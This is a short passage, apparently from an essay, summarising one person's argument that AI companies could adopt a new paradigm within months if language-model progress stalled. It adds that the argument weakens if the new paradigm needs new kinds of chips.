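He also thinks companies could adopt a new paradigm quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to building bigger computers, which now exist. If progress with language models stalled, companies would try the alternatives they already know about and resume progress after a few months of confusion. They could switch this quickly if the new method runs well on GPUs and shows its advantage in small tests, but they might overlook a design whose advantage appears only at large scale.

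The argument is much weaker for new hardware. Every advance on Alexander's list since 2010 ran on GPUs or similar chips, which companies could already buy. If a paradigm needed a new kind of chip, companies would also have to wait for the chip and its software.
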